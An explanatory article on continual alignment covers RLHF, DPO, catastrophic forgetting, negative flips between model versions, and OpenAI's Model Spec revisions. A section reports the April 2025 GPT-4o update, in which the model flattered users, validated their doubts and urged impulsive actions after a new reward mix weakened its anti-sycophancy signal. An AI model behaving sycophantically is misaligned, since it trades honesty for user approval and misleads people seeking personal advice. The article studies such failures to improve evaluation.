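# Keeping Aligned Language Models Stable and Consistent While Their Preference Targets Change

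## What is a preference target, and what should survive when it changes?

A preference target is the standard for good answers that developers train a language model to meet at a given time. It may be a set of human comparisons between answers, a reward model that scores answers, or a written policy. Training a model to meet such a standard is called alignment. The standard often changes after training, and developers then have to update a model that already follows the old one.

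Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025), in *The Realignment Problem*, illustrate this with a user who writes that severe anxiety is affecting their work, sleep and relationships, and asks how to start feeling better. The old policy requires the model to avoid mental health altogether, so it declines and refers the user to a professional. The new policy permits supportive general advice, so the updated model expresses sympathy, notes that it is not a licensed provider, mentions friends and family, and suggests grounding exercises such as deep breathing and a helpline in case of crisis.

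The new policy removes the refusal but changes little else. The referral to a professional appears in both answers and should stay. Behaviour the policy does not cover should also stay the same, such as the model's refusal to help with a poisoning or its ability to do arithmetic. But some behaviour has to change even though the policy does not list it. If the model now gives advice about anxiety but still refuses a question about grief, it has learned the new answer for one case and not the general rule. A single exchange cannot show whether an update meets all of these requirements.

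In conference slides on the same work, Sen Sharma and colleagues say that targets change when regulation, cultural norms or institutional risk tolerance shifts, and when organisations rewrite the guidelines for the people who label training data. Researchers call such change preference drift, whether it is gradual or sudden. Continual alignment means updating an already aligned model through a sequence of preference targets instead of aligning it once. In *Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2024) divide it into value alignment, which follows ethical guidelines and social norms, and preference alignment, which follows the differing wishes of groups and individuals. They note that value alignment requires a model to unlearn outdated notions as well as learn new ones.

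### How a target gets into a model

The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

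The data consist of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt $x$, an answer that an annotator chose ($y_c$), and an answer that the annotator rejected ($y_r$). Under the old mental-health policy, the annotator chooses the refusal and rejects the supportive reply.

To turn such pairs into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons. It assumes that every item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ gives

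$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two items have the same score, the judge is equally likely to pick either one. The judge picks the higher-scoring item about 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and about 88% when it is 2. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps.

A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt and an answer. Its training minimises

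$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. If the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.13. If it has them the wrong way round by 2 points, the loss is 2.13.

The last step does not simply maximise this score. A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and Lambert notes that a language model pushed too hard against it can produce repeated text, sudden changes of language or plain nonsense. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy that is most often the instruction-tuned model from before the run:

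$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big).$$

Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. In this direction, it grows large when the new model often gives answers that the reference model would rarely give.

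The best solution to this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The trained model is thus the reference model, reweighted by reward. This matters when a target changes, because the reference model may itself embody the old target. Suppose that it answers the anxiety question with a refusal 95% of the time and with supportive advice 5% of the time. To bring the two to even odds, the new reward must favour the advice by $\beta \ln 19$, or about $2.9\beta$. To reverse the proportions it must favour the advice by about $5.9\beta$. The penalty that protects the model's other behaviour also resists the one change that the new policy demands. Not every developer pays this price: Lambert reports that many teams dropped the penalty when they trained reasoning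 models, where the reward is harder to exploit and they wanted the model to explore further.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Solving the closed form for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from preference pairs:

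$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)\right].$$

The first term inside the brackets measures how much more likely the chosen answer is under the model being trained than under the reference model, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly by this measure get larger updates.

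The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers move relative to each other. A model that started with 19 refusals for every supportive answer could therefore double the odds of the supportive one, score better on the pair, and still refuse about nine times in ten. The probability of both answers can also fall, as long as the rejected one falls further. Lambert mentions a suspicion that the lost probability then goes to answers that no annotator compared, though the practical effect is not well known.

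### The assumption that preferences stand still

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that RLHF, Bradley-Terry and DPO all assume a reward that does not change over time, and that real changes in preference therefore show up in the data as label noise.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons of the refusal with the supportive answer. The 700 from before the policy change all favour the refusal, and the 300 from after it all favour the supportive answer. The best Bradley-Terry fit is a score gap of $\ln(700/300)$, about 0.85, in favour of the refusal. This gap implies a 70% chance of preferring the refusal, although the old guideline always favoured it and the new one never does. The fitted gap depends on how much data comes from each period. One remedy is to let the reward depend on time, as Son and colleagues propose.

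Another option is to train only on comparisons that reflect the current policy. Doing this from scratch means relabelling all the data, which Sen Sharma and colleagues consider too expensive to do at every policy change. It is cheaper to continue training the aligned model on new pairs alone. Each round then has a consistent target, but it leaves out the old pairs that preserved the old behaviour.

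### Stability and plasticity

Continual learning is the study of learning step by step from data whose distribution changes, and the field is much older than language models. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes the unexpected finding that started it. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues speculated that forgetting might be mild, because the many small changes a network makes for a new task could mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained simple networks on one set of data and then on another, and found that even a little training on the second set erased much of what the networks had learned from the first. The loss was far worse than in people, so they called it "catastrophic", and the field still uses the term catastrophic forgetting.

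The same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed together, so lack of capacity is not the explanation. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trained a small network on twenty versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. When all the data was shuffled together, the network's average accuracy was 83% after one pass and 89% after five. When it learned the tasks in sequence, its average accuracy was 53% with one pass through each task's data and fell to 43% with five.

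Engineers can slow the forgetting by restricting how much the network changes, but then it learns less. The paper *FIRE* (2026) defines stability as the ability to preserve earlier knowledge when new data arrive and plasticity as the ability to adapt to new tasks. Too much stability makes a model rigid, and too much plasticity makes it forget what it learned earlier. Van de Ven and colleagues trace the name for this trade-off, the stability-plasticity dilemma, to Grossberg in 1982. They also note that industry tends to deal with it by periodically retraining the whole network from scratch on all the data, despite the expense.

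In most of this literature, the correct answers to old tasks don't change. A rotated 7 is still a 7 after the network is trained on another angle, so stability is always worth having if it is easy to achieve. It may not be worth having when preferences change, because the old answers may no longer be correct.

### What an update can damage

An update to an aligned model can do harm in three ways. The most obvious is alignment forgetting, in which the model loses an earlier preference that still applies. For example, training on supportive advice could make the model more willing to explain how to obtain a lethal dose of medication.

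General abilities such as reasoning and coding can also suffer, a loss known as the alignment tax. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) gives it a simple definition. Let $C(\pi)$ be a model's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, over a set of benchmarks that have nothing to do with the alignment data. The loss is then

$$F(\pi_\theta) = C(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - C(\pi_\theta),$$

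so a model that falls from 0.71 to 0.68 has paid a tax of 0.03. The figure is an average, and a collapse in mathematics can hide behind small gains elsewhere.

The third kind of damage is to the coherence of the model's judgments. The model that helps with anxiety but refuses to help with grief may pass every test its developers wrote, because each test checks one preference at a time and the fault is an inconsistency between preferences. Coherence is also the hardest of the three to measure. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) list "normative consistency" among the concerns of continual alignment, but they found no dedicated benchmark for it that includes clashes between norms.

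### Forgetting and conflict

The same survey criticises research on continual alignment for treating two different problems as one. In alignment forgetting, a behaviour that used to comply with the target gets worse. In alignment conflict, two active norms cannot both be satisfied, so someone has to drop one, rank it lower or limit it to certain contexts. Chen and colleagues say that most current methods address only forgetting.

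The distinction matters because the remedies pull in opposite directions. If the model has begun to forget that it should not give out lethal doses, mixing old refusals of such requests back into the training data is a sensible repair. If the old refusals are refusals to discuss anxiety, the same step gives the model contradictory labels for the same prompt and recreates the judge who never existed. A retention method has no means of telling the two cases apart unless somebody supplies the information. Chen and colleagues summarise continual alignment as minimising

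$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}^{(t)}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{<t}) - \gamma\,\mathcal{M}_{<t},$$

where the first term is the loss on the current preferences, $\mathcal{R}$ penalises distance from earlier aligned versions of the model, and $\mathcal{M}$ is an optional memory of earlier preferences. Raising $\lambda$ protects whatever the earlier versions did, valid or not. The survey accordingly says that methods must reweight competing memories instead of treating all of the past as equally reusable, and it calls the problem one of arbitration as well as retention. Somebody has to settle how far recent data should override older data, whether safety constraints should outrank local preferences, and whether one averaged standard can serve cultures with different values.

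The mental-health case is an easy conflict because the new policy completely replaces the old rule. It would be harder if the old rule still applied to children, because each answer would then be right for some users. Even the easy case requires sorting the old comparisons. The realignment method TRACE starts by dividing them into those to reverse, those to discard and those to keep.

### Reading the scores

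Researchers usually judge a sequence of updates with two numbers that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced. Let $a_{i,j}$ be the score on preference $j$ after training stage $i$, with $T$ stages in all. Average performance is the mean score of the final model, and backward transfer is the average change in each earlier score since the stage that taught it:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{T,i}, \qquad \mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,i}-a_{i,i}\right).$$

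Suppose a model scores 80 on preference 1 after the first stage, then 70 on preference 1 and 85 on preference 2 after the second. Average performance is $(70+85)/2 = 77.5$, and backward transfer is $70-80 = -10$. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato equate large negative backward transfer with catastrophic forgetting. In their rotated-digit experiment, backward transfer was −0.08 with one pass over each task and −0.40 with five.

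The −10 is a failure if preference 1 still holds, but at least a partial success if the developer has withdrawn it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) similarly distinguishes harmful from beneficial forgetting, and counts the removal of private data as beneficial. The standard formulas do not include this distinction. Suppose each score is the percentage of test pairs on which the model chooses the answer that the preference favours, and the new policy completely reverses preference 1. The score on the reversed preference is then 100 minus the score on the original. Three possible models compare as follows.

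| Score on preference 1 after stage 2 | Score on preference 2 | Average performance | Backward transfer | Average under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 85 | 82.5 | 0 | 52.5 |
| 70 | 85 | 77.5 | −10 | 57.5 |
| 10 | 85 | 47.5 | −70 | 87.5 |

The usual metrics rank the models in exactly the wrong order. If the developer withdraws the preference without replacing it with its opposite, it makes sense to leave that preference out of both averages.

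A real experiment gave results close to the worked example. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model first on helpfulness and then on harmlessness, with pairs from a public dataset of human comparisons. They measured accuracy as the percentage of test pairs on which training shifted the model towards the chosen answer over the rejected one, relative to the original model, so 50 is neutral. Accuracy on harmlessness rose from 41.1 to 59.7 in the second stage, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 66.1 to 55.4. That is a backward transfer of −10.7, which erased about two thirds of the helpfulness gain. The drop counts as forgetting because nobody had withdrawn the preference for helpful answers, and the researchers found no pairs with reversed labels between the two sets and under 1% overlap in prompts.

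The size of the loss depended on the order of training and on the data. When the team trained on harmlessness first, accuracy on it fell by only 5.6 points in the second stage. With a different dataset that had a much stronger safety signal, harmlessness accuracy stayed at about 96 through the later training on helpfulness. Bhandari and colleagues also tracked individual pairs and found that some got worse while others improved, so a steady average could hide considerable change.

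## What happens to users when a deployed model gets a new target?

Bhandari and colleagues chose both of their preference targets and decided when to switch. Users of a commercial model have no control over when the company changes its target or what it changes to, and they see the result in their next conversation. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at least publishes its written target, the Model Spec, so users can follow it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the document as its formal framework for model behaviour.

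OpenAI's Model Spec changes often. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the February 2025 version set a warm and empathetic default style and gave guidance on formatting. In August 2025, the company compared the Spec with the views of over 1,000 people worldwide. They largely agreed with it, and OpenAI adopted changes based on the disagreements, according to its *Collective alignment* (2025). Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) mentions another version, dated 18 August 2026, with clarifications about teenagers and a section on the model's capabilities and limits.

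Ten weeks after that, on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it did so because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets firm boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

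The revision kept some preferences, lowered the rank of one and dropped others. The blogger thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command, which settles whose instructions prevail, much as before. The rule on controlling side effects moved from the root level, which only the Spec itself can set, to a level that users can explicitly override. OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance, arguing, according to Infobae, that style should adapt to each user's language, culture and preferences. OpenAI also added guidance on supporting human oversight and correction.

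Anyone who tests the next model against the old one has to sort the test cases by whether the preference being tested was retired or is still in force. A lower score is harmless on a retired formatting rule but counts as alignment forgetting on a red line. People can disagree about the sorting. For example, thezvi objects that the retired sections on loving humanity and being curious were never matters of style. If the new value of care still covers the preference described in the section on loving humanity, that preference remains in force under another name.

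The new version also covers users who change their minds. A user's later instruction overrides an earlier one only if the user makes the override explicit. Suppose someone has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a lava cake, the model should check with them before ordering, but if they say they want it despite their earlier instruction, it should place the order.

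Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also published a new version of its target document, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026. The new version replaced a list of separate principles with a longer explanation of the reasons behind them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* likens OpenAI's reorganisation to Anthropic's approach. Thezvi sees the two companies moving apart, with OpenAI keeping to rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue.

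Rewriting the document that describes a model's intended behaviour does not change the model. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Newsroom America reports that the company is still exploring training methods to close the gap. Users experience the behaviour that training rewarded, which can change while the document stays the same.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

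In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged such behaviour at the time.

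OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and user approval. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone and were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

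An example with invented numbers shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.4, while a new signal gives them 0 and 1. If the primary signal has a weight of 80% and the new one 20%, the candid answer wins by 0.80 to 0.52. Now add a second new signal with the same scores and weight as the first, which reduces the primary signal's weight to 60%. The flattering answer now wins by 0.64 to 0.60, although the primary signal's scores haven't changed. A team that tested each new signal separately would have missed the problem.

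OpenAI did not publish the weights and called its explanation an early assessment. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. In an earlier, shorter post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

OpenAI's tests before release wrongly favoured the new model. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers did report that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive numbers over these impressions, and later called that the wrong decision. The comparison test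 was a poor safeguard in any case, because a test that measures approval will favour a model that has learned to win it.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI said it had not fully recognised how many relied on it for deeply personal advice.

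Nobody had withdrawn the preference against flattery, so its loss was alignment forgetting, even though the cause was a new mix of rewards rather than a later round of training on different pairs. Restoring the old version was a good remedy because the old target still held. After a real change of policy, a rollback would also bring back the outdated behaviour, and in either case it discards whatever the update had improved. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a launch, even when the comparison tests looked good.

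### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Outside researchers had tried to measure changes in ChatGPT two years earlier. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks, including mathematics, sensitive questions and programming. In the first version of their paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

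Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that these results showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. Every number in the arithmetic test was prime. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it was not, so a change in the default answer looked like a sharp drop in arithmetic ability. In the programming test, the June version put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as errors.

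Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added an equal number of composite numbers. On this balanced test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50%, so the March version was doing more than guessing. The researchers traced part of the decline to the June version's weaker response to the instruction to think step by step. This is also a change in behaviour, since another prompt might have restored the ability. Whether the ability remained made little difference to users whose software ran the model's code directly, because that software stopped working.

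### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose a company tests both versions on 1,000 questions, with these results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 450 | 150 |
| Old version wrong | 200 | 200 |

Accuracy has risen from 60% to 65%, so the company can truthfully announce an improvement, but 150 answers that used to be right are now wrong. A user who had learned to trust the model on those questions now gets worse service without warning.

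The average cannot reveal this, because it records only a difference:

$$\text{new accuracy} - \text{old accuracy} = \text{positive flips} - \text{negative flips},$$

where each term is a share of all questions. A rise from 60% to 65% is compatible with no negative flips at all. It is also compatible with 35% of all answers going from right to wrong, provided that the new version correctly answers every question the old one got wrong.

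Two studies of language models define the negative flip rate differently. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) divides negative flips by all questions, which gives 15% in the example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the questions that the old version got right, which gives 25%. The difference is large when the old version was weak. The table converts some of their results to show both rates. HellaSwag and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

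| Update | Test | Accuracy, old to new | Flips, share of all questions | Flips, share of those the old version got right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2 | HellaSwag | 72.7% to 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% | Echterhoff and colleagues |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | GSM8K | 26.7% to 29.9% | 11.6% | 43% | Echterhoff and colleagues |
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | GSM8K | 3.4% to 30.0% | 2.0% | 59% | Echterhoff and colleagues |
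| Qwen2 to 2.5 | MMLU-Pro | 33.3% to 41.5% | 9.1% | 27% | Sheng and Lu |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | 31.7% to 31.1% | 9.2% | 29% | Sheng and Lu |

The Phi 1 update has by far the lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. The old model solved hardly any of the problems, so it had few right answers to lose, but the new model got more than half of those problems wrong.

Echterhoff and colleagues found more flips where the overall gain was small, partly because a much better model gets fewer questions wrong. The pattern is weaker in the data from Sheng and Lu, who count only questions that the old version got right. On MMLU-Pro, the flip rate falls from about 29% for the updates with the smallest gains to 25% for the one with the largest. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the update with the largest gain also had the highest flip rate, 47%. However, accuracy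 on GPQA was close to chance, and a new version can easily miss a question that the old one guessed correctly.

*MUSCLE* also reports flip rates of more than 60% for some updates. The highest rates came from a dialogue summarisation task, where summaries were scored by how many words they shared with one written by a person. Any drop in that score, however slight, counted as a negative flip. Two equally good models would rarely write identical summaries, so we would expect a rate near 50% even with no real decline. The 10% rate on HellaSwag is better evidence that something went wrong for users.

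The flip rate misses some changes. In the example above, both versions were wrong on 200 questions, but they may have given different wrong answers. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that this matters because people learn to work around a model's familiar mistakes. They propose a second measure, which counts every case where the new version is wrong and its answer differs from the old version's.

### Training a new version to agree with the old one

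*MUSCLE* studies a common arrangement in which a company adapts a general base model to one task by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights. When the base model changes, the company has to train a new adapter. The method in *MUSCLE* then trains this new adapter further into a "compatibility adapter", which should keep the new model's gains while losing fewer of the old model's correct answers.

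The training goes through example texts one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If the adapter's most likely prediction for the next token is correct, the training pulls it towards the predictions of the new model. If it is wrong, the training pulls it towards those of the old model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[m_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_i^{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_i\big) + (1-m_i)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_i^{\text{new}}\,\|\,p_i\big)\Big],$$

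where $p_i$ is the adapter's probability distribution for token $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if its prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Both versions have to be in memory during training, but users need only the finished model.

For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the method reduced negative flips on HellaSwag from 10.3% to 6.1% of all questions, a cut of about 40%. Accuracy also rose from 72.9% to 79.5%, so some of the reduction may come from the model being more accurate rather than agreeing more closely with the old one. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, copying the old model only where the adapter was wrong reduced flips by 34%, compared with 26% when copying it for every token.

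The method helped little when the gap between versions was large. When Phi 1.5 replaced Phi 1, it prevented almost none of the flips on GSM8K and lowered accuracy by 3 points, and Echterhoff and colleagues question whether agreement with such a weak predecessor is desirable. They also warn that the new model could inherit the old one's biases. All their tests have fixed answer keys. When a new policy changes the key, as in the anxiety example, a change scored as a negative flip under the old key can be a positive flip under the new one, and a method that falls back on the old model could bring back the refusal.

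### Predicting which answers will get worse

If flips are unavoidable, a company might try to detect them as they happen and send the risky questions to a person or to the old model. In August 2026, Sheng and Lu tested whether this is possible. They studied five updates between successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus the much larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3, on six tests of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

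One candidate warning sign was the new model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own answer. Others compared the two versions on the same text, for example by how much more likely the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one. The researchers scored each sign by the probability that it ranks a random negative flip as riskier than a random answer that stayed right, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

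No sign worked in every case. Confidence alone scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, but it was less reliable on programming, where it scored 0.42 for one update, worse than chance. Comparisons between versions helped most often on programming and harder mathematics, though not for every update. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that a multiple-choice answer depends on a single decision, whereas a fluent and confident program can fail because of an error in any line. Combining several comparisons rarely improved on the best single one.

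Those scores also depend on knowing which questions the old model got right, which nobody knows in actual use. Without that knowledge, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. The drop was smaller for some comparisons between versions, such as the update from Llama 3 to 3.1 on one programming test, where the score fell from 0.74 to 0.72.

Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In the best of three cases, this repaired 5 of 17 negative flips on a programming test and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In another, it repaired about a quarter of the flips but lowered accuracy slightly, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. They picked the warning signs after seeing the results, so a company that had to choose them in advance would probably do worse.

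### What outsiders can infer from a changed answer

Neither study of flips isolates the effect of a new preference target. Phi 2 differs from Phi 1.5 in training data and size. Gemma 2, one of the models Sheng and Lu tested, has 9 billion parameters, while its predecessor had 7 billion. The flip rates therefore reflect every change between two releases, and alignment training may have caused many of the flips or hardly any.

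Outsiders know even less about a closed model, because they cannot see the internal probabilities needed to check for most of these warning signs, and the company may not announce what it has changed. OpenAI did not proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Even with full access to the training process, OpenAI could offer only a tentative account of which changes had made GPT-4o sycophantic.

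A published specification only partly helps explain why a model's behavior changed. If ChatGPT's formatting changed in November 2026, the retirement of the style guidance would be an obvious likely cause, but a new base model or different training data could have the same effect. To separate these causes, researchers have to change only the preferences and keep the base model and the rest of the training fixed. They can do that with open models, but not with the one behind ChatGPT.

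## Why does training on new preferences erode old behaviour?

A language model uses the same weights for all its answers, so training it on advice about anxiety can also change how it responds to questions about lethal doses. Some training methods erode old behaviour far more than others, and researchers disagree about why.

### Gradient interference

The gradient of a loss records how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Training lowers the loss by moving the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient for a new preference and $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient for an old one. A step of size $\eta$ along the new task's negative gradient changes the old loss by about

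$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

If the dot product of the gradients for the old and new preferences is positive, a training step on the new preference improves the model on both. If it is negative, the step improves the model on the new preference but makes it worse on the old one, which is called gradient interference.

Suppose a model has two weights, the gradients of its old and new losses are $g_{\text{old}} = (1, 0)$ and $g_{\text{new}} = (-0.6, 0.8)$, and the learning rate is $\eta = 0.1$. A gradient step on the new loss lowers it by about 0.1. The dot product of the two gradients is −0.6, so the same step raises the old loss by about 0.06. With a new gradient of $(0, 1)$, the old loss would have stayed about the same. Some training methods therefore remove the conflicting part of the new gradient before each step.

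The formula is less useful for a model that has just finished learning the old preference, because $g_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero. The damage then depends on curvature, meaning how sharply the old loss rises as the weights move away from their current values. If the curvature along one weight is 4, moving that weight by 0.5 raises the old loss by $\tfrac12 \times 4 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5$. Moving another weight by the same amount doesn't change the old loss if the loss is flat in that direction.

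Bhandari and colleagues looked for interference in their two-stage DPO experiments by measuring the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is −1 when they point in opposite directions and 0 when they are at right angles. In the example above it is −0.6. The average in their eight runs ranged from −0.007 to 0.028, so the gradients were almost at right angles, whether the first preference got worse or improved. They conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause of forgetting. The evidence is limited, since they took only five to eight measurements per run and covered only the adapter, about 1% of the model's parameters. A slight opposition could also add up over hundreds of steps.

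### Staying close to the starting model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce answers written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning (RL) reinforces the model's own high-scoring answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how much each method makes a model forget.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use in separate experiments. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation. SFT and RL used the same prompts. For SFT, larger models wrote the mathematics and chemistry answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. For RL on the language tasks, they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was 1 for success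 and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

The team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills. As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on tests of knowledge, common sense and programming barely changed. The SFT models reached similar accuracy on the new task but lost much of their earlier ability. The loss was worst when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp decline in other skills. SFT on chemistry gave the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so using a bigger model did not help.

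Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. A developer could therefore make this prediction without the old data. The researchers tested it most thoroughly on a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, where any even label counted as correct for an even digit. They then trained the network only on digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

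Such a task has many equally correct solutions, and some are much further from the starting model than others. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 18% and each odd label 2%. Raising every even label to 20% would make it fully accurate, and the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one would be $\ln(1/0.9)$, about 0.11. Putting all the probability on the label 0 would be just as accurate, but the divergence would be $\ln(1/0.18)$, about 1.71. One set of SFT examples taught this second solution, labelling every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1.

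In this experiment a curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), and the same curve fitted both RL and SFT. The size of the weight changes explained between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether KL divergence itself affects forgetting, which a correlation cannot prove. They calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point and used those for SFT. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained with RL. When they trained a network by SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained one, it matched the RL network's trade-off. So in the digit task, SFT caused forgetting because of the labels chosen, not because of the training method.

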